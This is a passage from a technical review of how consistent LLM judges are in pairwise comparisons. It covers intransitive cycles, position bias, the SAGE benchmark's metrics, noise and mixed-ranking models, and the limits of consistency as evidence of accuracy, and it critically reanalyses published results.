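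The non-transitivity ratio also grows with the size of the set. With the baseline method, Llama 3.1 70B's ratio was 7.2 percent for sets of four and 15.2 percent for sets of five, while GPT-4o's rose from 11.7 to 24.3 percent. For a fixed set size, the ratio still depends heavily on the answers and prompts. In a separate test by Wang and colleagues, with prompts about factuality, coherence and helpfulness, Llama 3.1 70B averaged 44.7 percent on sets of four, about six times its rate in the main test.

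Ties also account for most of the non-transitivity in the best-known results for GPT-4-Turbo, an older judge. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested it on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 varied instructions. They chose trios of language models and had the judge compare the three answers to each instruction in pairs. The judge compared each pair twice in each order. They averaged its probabilities and counted an average between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie.

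Their percentage of non-transitive cases is the share of instructions on which a trio's results violate transitivity, including tie violations. For GPT-4-Turbo, it was 3.98 percent when the three models differed clearly in strength and 8.45 percent when all three were similar. Without the tie band, the figures fall to 0.25 and 2.86 percent, so 66 to 94 percent of the violations, depending on the trio, resulted from how the team treated near-even probabilities.

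The tie band also changes how the judges compare. With the band, GPT-3.5-Turbo violated transitivity on 21 to 23 percent of instructions, several times as often as GPT-4-Turbo. Without it, the rate was at most 2 percent, about the same as GPT-4-Turbo's. GPT-3.5-Turbo tended to favour one position whatever the answers were, so averaging over both orders pushed many of its probabilities towards one half, where small differences decide whether a pair counts as a tie. Its low rate without the band is therefore not evidence of good judgment. Xu and colleagues suggest that other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer answers, may have kept its verdicts transitive.

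### Measuring the degree of intransitivity

Counting violations treats near misses and gross contradictions alike. If a judge is certain that x beats y and that y beats z, it violates transitivity whether its probability that x beats z is 0.49 or 0. Xu and colleagues therefore add a soft measure, which checks how well the three probabilities fit a Bradley-Terry model. Under that model, any two of them determine the third. With q(x,y) for the judge's probability that x beats y, the prediction for the first pair is

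q̂(x,y) = σ(logit q(x,z) − logit q(y,z))

(The paper's formula has the opposite sign in the exponent, which would predict the chance that y beats x.) The measure compares the actual and predicted probabilities for each of the three pairs using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard way to quantify the distance between two distributions, and averages the three results.

The soft score captures differences that a simple count misses. Two of Xu and colleagues' trios had the same violation rate of 3.98 percent for GPT-4-Turbo, but their soft scores were 0.112 and 0.122. However, a transitive judge can also fit Bradley-Terry poorly. Suppose a judge gives x over y, y over z and x over z a probability of 0.99 each. Its preferences give a clear ranking and satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. But because q(x,z) and q(y,z) are equal, the formula predicts that x beats y only half the time. The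 soft score for this judge is about 0.13 with natural logarithms, within the range of 0.11 to 0.14 that Xu and colleagues report for GPT-4-Turbo. A high soft score can therefore come from decisive preferences as well as inconsistent ones.

Averaging over instructions can hide cycles completely. When Xu and colleagues compared 20 models by their average win rates over all instructions, they found no cycles, although individual instructions had produced some. When they used one call per comparison, with the responses in random order, the averages did contain a cycle, in which Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B. A leaderboard without cycles is therefore weak evidence that a judge is consistent on a single question, which is the kind of consistency that matters when its verdicts serve as rewards.

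### SAGE and its two metrics

The most complete audit of this kind is SAGE, a test suite from Feng and colleagues. Its 650 questions come from RewardBench 2 and WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The questions cover factuality, mathematics, safety, following precise instructions, and keeping to the topic. For each question, the judge gives two verdicts on each of the 15 pairs of answers and may declare ties.

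Six models, ranging from Gemini 2.5 Pro down to Llama 3.2 1B, wrote the answers in the easy set, while Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all those in the hard set. To check that the second set is harder, Feng and colleagues had a reward model score the answers and found that scores for the same question varied less in the hard set. They also timed 20 graduate-level researchers, who needed 7.3 minutes per comparison on the easy set and 10.4 on the hard set. The difficulty doesn't seem to depend on Gemini's style, because when another model wrote the hard answers, the one judge they retested scored almost exactly the same.

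SAGE reports two metrics. Intra-pair instability is the share of the 15 pairs on which the two orders give contradictory verdicts. It is a flip rate that also counts changes between a win and a tie, and it includes noise because each order runs only once. Weak total order violation is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that must change to produce a consistent ranking, with ties allowed. Feng and colleagues present the first as a local measure and the second as a global one that detects intransitivity.

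Feng and colleagues tested 13 general-purpose models as judges, most of them from 2024 and 2025. On the easy set, instability averaged 15 percent and ranged from 7 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 28 percent for Claude 3 Haiku. On the hard set, it averaged 41 percent and ranged from 25 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 57 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. This increase is worrying for reinforcement learning, the use that the hard set imitates. They write that Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both fail in nearly a quarter of difficult cases, but their table supports this only for Gemini. The GPT-5 version they tested, GPT-5-Chat, was inconsistent on 44 percent of the hard pairs.

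The team also compared six models trained specifically as judges with the models they were built from. On the hard set, five of the six were more stable than the originals. For example, Skywork's judge had an instability of 44 percent, against 57 percent for the Llama model it was built from. The exception was JudgeLRM-3B, whose instability was 76 percent, against 69 percent for the original.

In a study with 20 graduate students and a sample of 50 questions, people were also inconsistent, with rates of 15 percent on the easy set and 33 percent on the hard set. Feng and colleagues conclude that human judgment is an unreliable gold standard. But they gave the two orders of each pair to different people, so that nobody could remember an earlier verdict. The human figures therefore measure disagreement between people, while the model figures measure how often one judge contradicts itself.

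### Why SAGE's global metric mostly counts flips

SAGE's order-violation score is supposed to add information about transitivity. But the formula counts changes over all 30 verdicts, including both orders of each pair, and this ties it closely to the instability score. A consistent ranking must give the same result for a pair in both orders. If the judge's two verdicts on a pair conflict, at least one of them has to change. Each conflicting pair therefore adds at least one change, and no single change can repair two pairs. With 15 pairs per question, it follows that

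order violation ≥ 15 × instability

for every question, and so also for the averages. The table compares this minimum with some of the reported scores.

| Judge and set | Instability | Minimum order violation | Reported order violation | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, easy | 0.072 | 1.08 | 1.091 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, hard | 0.250 | 3.75 | 4.079 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5-Chat, hard | 0.436 | 6.54 | 6.700 | 0.16 |
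| Llama 3.1 8B, hard | 0.573 | 8.60 | 8.869 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, hard | 0.460 | 6.90 | 7.756 | 0.86 |
| Human annotators, hard | 0.332 | 4.98 | 6.523 | 1.54 |

For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the easy set, swap flips account for about 99 percent of the order-violation score. The remainder is about seven of the run's 19,500 verdicts, or between 2 and 12 allowing for rounding. So the judge was inconsistent in a way that flips could not explain on at most 12 of the 650 questions. Across the 13 judges, flips account for 94 to 99 percent of the score on the easy set and 89 to 98 percent on the hard set. This overlap helps explain why the two metrics rank judges in nearly the same order, and it means their agreement is not independent evidence that judges are intransitive.

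Subtracting the minimum doesn't produce a clean measure of cycles either. When the judge's two verdicts on a pair conflict, a ranking can put either item first, and only one verdict has to change. A cycle that includes such a pair can therefore be removed without adding to the excess. In the earlier example with six verdicts, changing the last one removes both the flip and the cycle, so the excess is zero. Reversing a pair on which the judge was stable takes two changes, so the excess mainly reflects cycles among stable pairs. GPT-5-Chat had the lowest excess of all 13 judges on the hard set, but it was inconsistent on 44 percent of pairs and so had fewer stable pairs that could form a cycle.

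The human annotators' excess is higher than any model's, but the verdicts on each question came from more than one person. Mixing verdicts from annotators with different rankings can produce a cycle even when each annotator's ranking is transitive.

It is clearer to measure antisymmetry and transitivity separately. The tester first reports the flip rate, then keeps only the triples in which all three pairs had the same winner in both orders. The share of these stable triples that are circular measures intransitivity without counting flips again. The tester should also report how many triples were stable, because a judge that flips often may leave too few to measure intransitivity reliably.

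### What an audit costs

Feng and colleagues' figure of under $7 for 19,500 calls depends on using a cheap judge, priced at about $0.15 per million input tokens (words or parts of words). Prompts in the hard set average 1,911 tokens, so the judge reads about 37 million tokens in a full run, which costs $5.60 at that price. A judge priced at $5 per million would cost about $190, plus the cost of any explanations it writes.

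The number of calls also grows quickly with the number of answers. A round robin in both orders takes 30 calls per question for six answers, 56 for eight and 380 for 20. Sampling triples can take fewer calls. Each triple takes six, and a random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the share of circular triples however large the set is. The tester has to sample whole triples, because a random half of the pairs would include all three pairs for only one triple in eight.

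Sampling can also spread the calls over more questions. SAGE's 19,500 calls cover 13,000 overlapping triples from 650 questions, but they could instead cover 3,250 separate triples, each from a different question. Which design is more precise depends on ρ, the correlation between triples from the same question. With 20 triples per question, this correlation multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 + 19ρ. SAGE's round robin has four times as many triples, so it is less precise only when ρ exceeds 3/19, or about 0.16. If some questions produce many cycles and most produce none, using more questions is likely to be better.

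The sampled design has two drawbacks. It needs 9,750 answers for the judge to compare, while SAGE's needs 3,900, which matters if the tester has to generate them. It also can't show how cycles are distributed within a question, so it would miss a case like the document on which 17 of 56 triples were circular.

### How precise the rates are

Triples from one question are not independent observations, because they share answers and verdicts. The independent observations in Gupta and Kumar's data are the 30 documents. Mistral Small's coherence rate of 4.1 percent corresponds to about 69 circular triples out of 1,680, but a single document contributed 17 of the 69, and without it the rate would be 3.2 percent. If 10 of the 30 documents contain a cycle, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of affected documents runs from about 19 to 51 percent.

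A clustered bootstrap gives a confidence interval for the cycle rate. The tester draws questions at random with replacement, keeps all the verdicts on each question together, and recalculates the rate. After a few thousand repeats, the middle 95 percent of the results form the 95 percent confidence interval. To compare two judges on the same questions, the tester should recalculate the difference between their rates in each resample, since many of the same questions are probably hard for both.

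Feng and colleagues ran two judges ten times each on the same questions, and the standard deviation of SAGE's instability score was below 0.3 percentage points for both. They describe the scores as very stable, but this test does not show how much the scores would change with different questions.

That second uncertainty can be several times larger. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 7.2 percent on the easy set would have a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points if flips were independent within a question, and 1.0 point if each question had either no flips or only flips. The 95 percent margins would be about 0.5 and 2 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1.5 points higher, so whether SAGE separates the two judges on the easy set depends on how the flips are clustered.

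When an audit finds no cycles, the bootstrap returns an interval of zero width, which is misleading. By a common rule of thumb, the upper 95 percent limit is three divided by the number of questions. With 650 questions and no cycles, the true share of questions with a cycle could be as high as about 0.5 percent.

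## What causes cycles: noise, position bias, shifting criteria and mixed rankings

The remedy for a cycle depends on its cause. Extra samples reduce the effect of noise, for example, but don't help when a judge weighs accuracy in one comparison and style in the next. Researchers have proposed four main explanations, which in their pure forms predict different results when a tester repeats the comparisons.

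| Cause | Rerun with the same answer orders | Win rates averaged over many runs in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The cycle usually disappears, and new ones run in either direction | No cycle |
| Position bias | The cycle returns | No cycle |
| Criteria that vary between pairs | The cycle returns | The cycle remains |
| Mixed rankings | Cycles come and go, but can favour one direction | A weak cycle can remain |

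### Noise

Suppose a judge follows a Bradley-Terry model in which x beats y 60 percent of the time and y beats z 60 percent of the time. The model implies that x beats z 69 percent of the time, so the preferences are coherent. With one verdict per pair, the judge still produces the cycle "x over y, y over z, z over x" with probability 0.60 × 0.60 × 0.31, and the reverse cycle with probability 0.40 × 0.40 × 0.69. Each is about 11 percent, so 22 percent of such triples are circular, close to the 25 percent expected from coin flips.

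The two directions of a cycle are equally likely under any Bradley-Terry model, so if repeated runs of a triple produce cycles that mostly go one way, Bradley-Terry noise can't be the whole explanation. Majority votes make cycles from this noise less common. In the example, taking the majority over 21 runs per pair reduces the rate from 22 percent to about 5 percent, and 101 runs reduce it to under 0.1 percent.

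In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu and colleagues argue that cycles come mainly from random error and that they help to locate it. Their noise model assumes a true ranking of n answers, and each verdict independently agrees with it with probability p, which is above one half. Consider a wrong verdict that puts a worse answer above a better one, where the two are d places apart in the true ranking. Each of the d − 1 answers between them completes a cycle if the judge gets both of its comparisons with the pair right, which has probability p². A correct verdict on the same pair needs two errors to end up in such a cycle. Answers outside the gap complete a cycle with probability p(1 − p) in either case. The expected numbers of three-answer cycles are therefore

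wrong verdict: (d − 1)p² + (n − d − 1)p(1 − p)

correct verdict: (d − 1)(1 − p)² + (n − d − 1)p(1 − p)

and the difference is (d − 1)(2p − 1). With four answers and p = 0.9, a wrong verdict on the best and worst answers appears in 1.62 cycles on average, and a correct one in only 0.02.

For neighbours in the ranking, d is 1 and the difference is zero, although the paper presents the inequality as holding at any distance. Judges make most of their mistakes on these close pairs, where cycles are least useful for identifying the wrong verdict. The argument also depends on errors being independent. A judge that overrates one long answer in every comparison makes consistent errors, which produce a wrong ranking without a cycle.

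Liu and colleagues checked the argument with simulated verdicts on 8 to 12 answers. Of the verdicts their method flagged as conflicting with the overall order, 85 percent were real errors, compared with 20 percent of all verdicts. But the simulation used the same noise model as the argument, so it confirms the mathematics without showing what causes cycles in real judges. They acknowledge that real error rates vary with difficulty and that answers with different strengths can produce genuine intransitivity.

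Better evidence on the amount of noise comes from Feng and colleagues, who gave a judge 800 comparisons 20 times each. They conclude that a verdict matches the judge's usual one at least 97 percent of the time. At that rate, noise would make two verdicts on a pair disagree less than 6 percent of the time, but the judges in SAGE contradicted themselves on an average of 41 percent of hard pairs after a swap. Temperature had little effect on one small Qwen judge, whose instability on the hard set stayed between 37.8 and 37.9 percent at settings from 0.1 to 0.9.

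Noise is thus a poor explanation for most flips, but it could still explain many cycles, because cycles are much rarer. Liu and colleagues found them in 5.0 to 8.2 percent of four-answer sets. An error rate of 2 to 3 percent, spread evenly over all pairs, would produce that many. If the errors were concentrated on answers next to each other in the ranking, the rate would have to be higher, because reversing one such pair gives another ranking, not a cycle.

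Errors can also be independent between pairs without being random between runs. A judge could make scattered mistakes that fit Liu and colleagues' model perfectly and repeat every one on a rerun. More samples would then not help, even though the pattern of cycles looked like noise.

### Position bias

If a judge always picks the first answer, the order of the answers in each prompt determines whether it produces a cycle. When the prompts list x before y, y before z and x before z, the verdicts form a ranking. Listing z before x in the third prompt produces a cycle instead. With random orders, a quarter of triples are circular, the same as if the judge flipped a coin. But if the tester always lists the answers in the same sequence, there are no cycles, and the judge gets a perfect transitivity score even though it ignores the answers' content.

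A weaker bias changes the winner only when the answers are close. If the judge otherwise follows a single ranking, any pair with the same winner in both orders agrees with that ranking, so a cycle must include at least one pair whose winner changes with the order. Position bias alone therefore can't explain cycles among stable triples.

Xu and colleagues looked for such cycles among the three models closest in strength, using GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. On 217 of the 805 instructions, the judge preferred the same answer in both orders for all three pairs. Its preferences violated transitivity on only one of these instructions (0.5 percent), compared with 67 of the other 588 (11.4 percent). Most of the 67 violations involved ties. Without the tie band, 22 remained (3.7 percent), along with the one among the 217.

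Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias is one cause of intransitivity but not the only one. They attribute the rest to the judge's reasoning, suggesting that its criteria may produce a rock-paper-scissors pattern when answers are close in quality. A single cycle among 217 instructions is weak evidence for this explanation. The gap between the groups doesn't isolate the effect of position bias either, because order matters most when answers are close, and close answers also produce more cycles for other reasons.

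This experiment averages over both orders, so x beats y exactly when p(x,y) is greater than p(y,x). A position effect that adds the same amount to the log-odds in both orders cancels out of this comparison, even if its size differs from pair to pair. The 22 full cycles in the order-sensitive group must therefore have some other cause, such as noise or a more complicated order effect.

Another of their experiments is more informative because it changed only how the analysis handled order. Averaging over both orders, instead of using one randomly chosen order per pair, reduced GPT-4-Turbo's transitivity violations by 17 to 44 percent depending on the trio, with the smallest reduction for the closest trio. This is good evidence that order causes some of the violations, although the counts include ties and averaging several calls also reduces noise.

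### Shifting criteria

A judge that considers several criteria can produce a cycle even without noise or position bias. Suppose three criteria rank three answers as follows.

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | x | y | z |
| Clarity | y | z | x |
| Detail | z | x | y |

A judge that picks the answer that wins on more criteria can produce a cycle. If x beats y on accuracy and detail, y beats z on accuracy and clarity, and z beats x on clarity and detail, the judge prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Each criterion is transitive and the rule never changes, but different criteria decide each pair. The judge would avoid the cycle if it scored each answer on each criterion and added the scores with fixed weights.

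The mathematician Kenneth May demonstrated this pattern in people in 1954 by asking 62 students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. The partners' order on each quality was a rotation of their order on the others. Seventeen students made circular choices, all in the same direction, and the group's majority choices were circular too. If each student had followed a Bradley-Terry model, the chance of all 17 cycles going the same way would have been about 1 in 65,000.

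The psychologist Amos Tversky described another cause of cycles in 1969, in which people ignore small differences on one criterion. He offered gambles whose chance of winning rose in small steps from 7 in 24 to 11 in 24 while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. Participants tended to choose the larger prize when the odds were nearly equal, but the better odds when the gap was large. Their choices could therefore form a cycle, with each gamble preferred to the next in the series but the last preferred to the first. A judge would behave similarly if it preferred the better-written answer except when it noticed a clear difference in accuracy.

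Tversky had selected the participants because they showed signs of this behaviour in a preliminary session. In 2011, Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober argued that much of the apparent intransitivity in such studies came from people choosing differently when they faced the same options again, which many studies had handled badly in their statistics. In their analysis, nearly all participants' choices were consistent with rankings that change from one choice to the next but are always transitive.

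A single cycle in a judge's verdicts is weak evidence of shifting criteria. If shifting criteria are the cause, the cycle should recur on reruns and in both presentation orders, and disappear when the judge applies one criterion at a time.

Feng and colleagues tested whether fixing the criteria makes judges more consistent. They suspected that judges apply different standards to different pairs of answers to the same question, which they call "situational preference". They had the judge write a rubric for each question, then use it for all 15 pairs of answers. On the hard set, this reduced the instability score by 16.1 percent and the order-violation score by 11.0 percent.

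These results show that a rubric can make a judge more stable, but they are weak evidence about cycles. The instability score compares two verdicts on the same two answers, so criteria that differ only between pairs can't affect it. As shown earlier, the order-violation score consists mostly of the same flips. If flips made up at least 89 percent of it here too, the drop in flips alone should have reduced it by at least 14 percent. It fell by only 11 percent, so the part that flips don't explain must have grown. That growth gives no sign that the rubric made preferences more transitive, though it may have occurred only because the judge had more stable pairs that could form cycles.

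The comparison also can't separate the effect of having a rubric from the effect of keeping it fixed. A better experiment would have the judge write a new rubric for every pair in one condition and reuse one rubric in the other. If shifting criteria cause cycles, the fixed rubric should produce fewer cycles among stable triples.

Xu and colleagues' results give this explanation less support. They gave GPT-4-Turbo a checklist of yes-or-no questions for each instruction, and the number of violations on the closest trio fell only from 68 to 64. When the tie band was removed, the number was 23 with or without the checklist. When the judge reasoned before answering, adding the checklist raised the number from 153 to 177. Xu and colleagues suggest that the automatically written checklists missed subtle differences between answers. The judge can also weigh the checklist items differently in each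 comparison, so this test isn't decisive either.

### Mixed rankings

A judge may also mix several rankings, each consistent on its own. Suppose that for each comparison the judge draws one of the rankings x-y-z, y-z-x and z-x-y with equal probability. Then x beats y, y beats z, and z beats x, each two-thirds of the time. With one verdict per pair, the three verdicts form a cycle a third of the time, and in eight of nine such cycles x beats y, y beats z, and z beats x.

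Chawla and colleagues propose that language models behave this way because their training data come from many people with incompatible values. They tested seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters on four tasks. The models picked the funnier of two jokes, the larger of two US cities, the isotope with the longer half-life, and the person a runaway car should hit. Each task had 50 items, and the models compared every pair repeatedly, using four prompts and both orders.

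The team first tested whether a single ranking with independent, identically distributed noise could explain the choices. Every such model satisfies strong stochastic transitivity. The test has four steps.

1. Calculate each item's average win rate against all the others, and sort the items by it.
2. For every triple i, j, k in that order, calculate the shortfall max(0, max(q(i,j), q(j,k)) − q(i,k)), and average it over all triples.
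3. Fit a curve that predicts each pair's win rate from the gap between the two items' average win rates. The curve can have any shape as long as a larger gap never lowers the prediction.
4. Simulate 1,000 datasets from this curve, with as many comparisons as the real data, and check how often their average shortfall is as large as the observed one.

The observed shortfall was too large in nearly all cases. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. The curve in step 3 only approximates the full family of single-ranking models, but the result does not depend on the logistic shape of Bradley-Terry.

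Chawla and colleagues repeated the test separately for each combination of prompt and answer order to rule out their influence. The excess shortfall remained statistically significant throughout, though its size varied widely. The median excess was 9 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas and 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations.

But keeping the order fixed doesn't remove position bias. Suppose x has a score of 1.5, y and z both have 0, the position effect is 1 in favour of the first answer, and the prompts always list y before z and both before x. Then x beats y 62 percent of the time and y beats z 73 percent of the time, but x beats z only 62 percent of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity fails even though the judge has a single ranking. Pooling both orders, as in the main analysis, cancels a constant position effect but also mixes the four prompts. A test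 that averages both orders within a single prompt would avoid both problems.

Having rejected a single ranking, the team fitted a mixture of up to five:

q(i,j) = Σₖ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ)]

Here πₖ is the probability of using ranking k, θᵢₖ is item i's score in that ranking, and αₖ is the probability that the judge picks at random instead of following the scores. The team summarises the probabilities πₖ as an effective number of rankings, which is 1 if the judge always uses one ranking and 2 if it uses two equally often. Estimates of this number ranged from 1.0 to 4.9.

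To check that the extra rankings weren't just fitting noise, Chawla and colleagues hid all the comparisons for a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. The mixture matched or beat a single ranking in most cases. The gains were largest on moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent on jokes and city populations. The researchers attribute the weaker results to those tasks mostly needing only one ranking. But they estimated more than one for five of the seven models on jokes, and in those cases the extra rankings added little predictive value.

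### How well do mixtures explain the violations?

In 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fitted mixture collapsed to a single ranking. A single ranking satisfies strong stochastic transitivity under the mixture model, yet all eight combinations had a significant excess of violations. For OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, the median excess was 7.7 percentage points, among the largest in the study. Something other than a mixture of rankings must have caused the excess in these eight cases.

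One possible explanation is a single ranking with different amounts of noise for different items. Suppose x, y and z have average scores of 2, 1 and 0, with normally distributed noise. If the standard deviation is 3 for x and 0.5 for the other two, x beats y 63 percent of the time, y beats z 92 percent of the time, and x beats z 74 percent of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires x to beat z at least 92 percent of the time. Chawla and colleagues' test rules out equal, independent noise, so it can't distinguish this judge from one that switches between rankings.

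Their example of city populations fits unequal noise quite well. In two of the rankings fitted to DeepSeek-R1 14B, with a combined weight of 41 percent, Denver is the third-largest of the 50 cities, but in the main ranking it is 41st. DeepSeek may be very uncertain about Denver without having several coherent views of American cities. Comparing the mixture's predictions with those of a model that has one score and one noise level per item would help settle this. Chawla and colleagues compared it only with models that have equal noise, and they acknowledge that they can't separate mixtures from correlated noise.

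The data also don't show which verdicts came from the same ranking, because each comparison was a separate call and the fit uses only the number of wins for each pair. One way to investigate would be to ask the judge for all three verdicts on a triple in one response. If the judge draws one ranking per response, the verdicts should be transitive within a response but differ between responses. The judge might also stay consistent just because it can see its earlier verdicts, so this test would be suggestive at best.

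Any ranking of x, y and z satisfies either one or two of the statements "x beats y", "y beats z" and "z beats x". In a mixture of rankings, the three win rates must therefore add up to between 1 and 2, which is easy to check. A judge that reliably counts criteria can produce a cycle in which each answer beats the next 90 percent of the time, but a mixture of rankings cannot, because those win rates add up to 2.7.

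Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested whether mixed rankings could explain the choices of five models, including GPT-5.2. The models decided which of two violations of moral principles was worse. The team used six sets of scenarios, each covering seven principles, in both orders, which gave 60 sets of choices across the five models. They removed most of the sampling noise by reading the probabilities that the models assigned to the first word or symbol of the answer instead of sampling repeated answers.

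In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking matched the more likely choice for every pair. The other 24 contained cycles that sampling noise can't explain. Only 13 sets were compatible with a mixture of rankings. A set can fit one ranking but no mixture if, for example, x beats y 95 percent of the time and y beats z 95 percent of the time, but x beats z only 55 percent of the time. The win rates of x over y, y over z and z over x then add up to 2.35, and a mixture of rankings allows at most 2.

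Position bias probably explains some of the cycles, because each set used only one presentation order. In 8 of 30 cases, reversing the order changed whether a single ranking fitted, and in 26 it changed the ranking or the pattern of violations.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged all 12 sets for each model, four of the five models satisfied both the single-ranking and the mixture conditions. Gemini's averaged choices fitted a mixture although none of its 12 separate sets did. The team calls this an "aggregation artifact". But averaging over orders is also the usual correction for position bias, so some of the improvement may be legitimate. Their analysis can't show how much, because it also averages over scenarios.

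The same problem affects Chawla and colleagues' mixtures, which they fitted to choices pooled over four prompts and two orders. Some of the fitted rankings may reflect differences between prompts rather than several rankings the model uses for the same prompt.

Their results conflict less than they seem to with Liu and colleagues' view that cycles are mostly random error. Strong stochastic transitivity can fail without any majority cycle, and an occasional error can make a single round of verdicts circular. Chawla and colleagues' test therefore doesn't show that most one-off cycles have a cause other than random error, but it casts doubt on the assumption that averaging away the noise would leave preferences that fit one scale. How far that applies to judges is uncertain, because none of the four tasks involved grading answers to a question. The closest task was choosing the funnier joke,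 where mixtures improved predictions little or not at all.

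## How much consistency says about accuracy

Flips and cycles matter mainly if they help a tester find judges that give wrong verdicts. Part of the connection between consistency and accuracy follows from logic alone, but the rest depends on how real judges behave, and the evidence on that is mixed.

### What contradictions prove

Suppose that one answer in every pair is better, and that a judge compares each pair in both orders without declaring ties. A flipped pair then contains one wrong verdict, while a stable pair contains none or two. With f as the flip rate, it follows that

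consistent accuracy ≤ 1 − f

f/2 ≤ average accuracy ≤ 1 − f/2

where the average covers both orders. A judge that flips on 40 percent of pairs has an average accuracy between 20 and 80 percent. One that flips on every pair is right exactly half the time, while one that never flips could score anything from 0 to 100 percent. If the judge can declare ties, a flipped pair may contain two errors, so the upper limits still hold but the lower one doesn't.

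Cycles give a similar but much weaker limit. If the true order is a ranking, a circular triple always contains one or two wrong verdicts, because three right verdicts would form the true ranking and three wrong ones its reverse. In a round robin every pair belongs to the same number of triples, so if a share t of the triples is circular,

t/3 ≤ accuracy ≤ 1 − t/3

These limits are loose. A judge that picks at random is 50 percent accurate, but its flip rate of 50 percent shows only that its accuracy is at most 75 percent, and its 25 percent rate of circular triples shows only that its accuracy is at most 92 percent. The circular-triple rates of 0.8 to 4.1 percent that Gupta and Kumar found show only that at least 0.3 to 1.4 percent of the verdicts were wrong.

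SAGE's order-violation score combines both kinds of evidence by counting the fewest verdicts that must change to give a consistent ranking. On the hard set, it shows that at least 13.6 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts were wrong, and flips alone account for 12.5 percentage points of that. Across the 13 judges, counting other inconsistencies as well as flips raises this minimum error rate by at most 3 percentage points.

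These limits apply to single verdicts, and a judge can do better when a tester combines its answers from both orders. Suppose it picks x with probability 0.9 when x comes first and 0.4 when x comes second. Its likelier verdict flips, but the average of 0.65 still favours x. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared two ways of combining the orders, with a tie earning half a point. Taking Llama 3.1 8B's likeliest verdict in each order and then combining the two gave a score of 56.7 percent on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. Averaging the probabilities first gave 73.1 percent. The two methods can differ only where the orders disagree, so the whole gain came from pairs on which the judge's likeliest verdict changed with the order.

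### Consistent judges that are wrong

A judge that always prefers the longer answer passes both the antisymmetry and transitivity tests, but its accuracy depends on the test set. If the better answer is longer in 70 percent of pairs, the judge scores 70 percent, and if someone has padded every wrong answer to be longer than the right one, it scores zero.

The problem extends beyond length. Reversing all of any judge's verdicts preserves every flipped pair and every cycle, though the cycles run the other way, but it turns an accuracy of 80 percent into 20 percent. The original and reversed judges therefore get the same score on any measure based only on flips and cycles. To tell them apart, the tester needs outside information, such as a few labelled pairs on which the judge clearly beats chance.

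Agreement across repeated runs of the same prompt, without swapping the order of the answers, is even weaker evidence of accuracy. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) describes judges with severe position bias whose repeated verdicts had a reliability coefficient above 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement. A judge that always picked the first answer would score 1. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two small judges scored each response three times. Llama 3 8B repeated its scores exactly in 97.3 percent of cases and Qwen2.5 7B in 92.3 percent, yet Llama's scores matched human ratings less well.

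However, a consistent bias doesn't always make a leaderboard's ranking wrong. Brocai and Becker cite 2025 work by Thakur and colleagues in which judges that agreed with people much less often than other judges did could still rank models about as well. If a judge overrates every model by the same amount, its scores are wrong but it still ranks the models correctly. A preference for long answers would distort the ranking more, because some models write longer answers than others.

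### Comparing consistency and accuracy across judges

Although consistency guarantees little, more consistent judges might still tend to be more accurate. Feng and colleagues tested this by comparing the scores of SAGE's 13 judges on the easy set with their error rates on RewardBench 2 and the adversarial part of LLMBar, a labelled test that pairs a correct answer with a wrong one written to look appealing. Less consistent judges tended to make more errors on both tests. On LLMBar, the rank correlation with error was 0.80 for instability and 0.79 for order violations. On RewardBench 2, the figures were 0.89 and 0.88.

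The four correlations amount to two pieces of evidence, because the two SAGE metrics mostly count the same flips. The order-violation score predicted errors slightly less well than instability did. With only 13 judges, the 95 percent confidence intervals are wide, roughly 0.4 to 0.95 for LLMBar and 0.6 to 0.97 for RewardBench 2. The true uncertainty is larger still, because nine of the judges come from just three model families.

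General model strength could explain much of the link between consistency and accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro is stronger than Llama 3.1 8B, so we would expect it to be both more consistent and more accurate. If strength correlated at 0.9 with both consistency and accuracy, and nothing else connected the two, consistency and accuracy would still correlate at 0.81. In that case, a tester could predict accuracy about as well from a general capability benchmark as from consistency.

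In SAGE's results, some judges' consistency doesn't match their size. Qwen3-4B, with only 4 billion parameters, was inconsistent on 39 percent of hard pairs, compared with 44 percent for GPT-5-Chat and 46 percent for the far larger DeepSeek V3.1. If Qwen3-4B also makes fewer errors than these two, consistency contains information that strength doesn't. If it makes more, choosing a judge by its flip rate would be a mistake. The overall correlations are compatible with either result.

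Feng and colleagues also had the judges score answers one at a time and measured how often these scores agreed with the same judge's pairwise verdicts. On the hard set, the rate was 33 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the fewest flips, and 40 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, which had the most. These two judges rank in opposite orders on the two kinds of consistency, so these measures can't both be good guides to accuracy on close pairs. Part of the difference may come from how often each judge gives two answers the same score.

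The difficulty of the pairs matters too. Brocai and Becker show that most inconsistency comes from close pairs, where even a well-calibrated judge often contradicts itself. If people prefer x to y 55 percent of the time and the judge does the same, two runs of the judge will disagree about half the time, and either answer does little harm. A flip on a pair with an obvious winner is far more worrying, but the overall flip rate counts both kinds equally.

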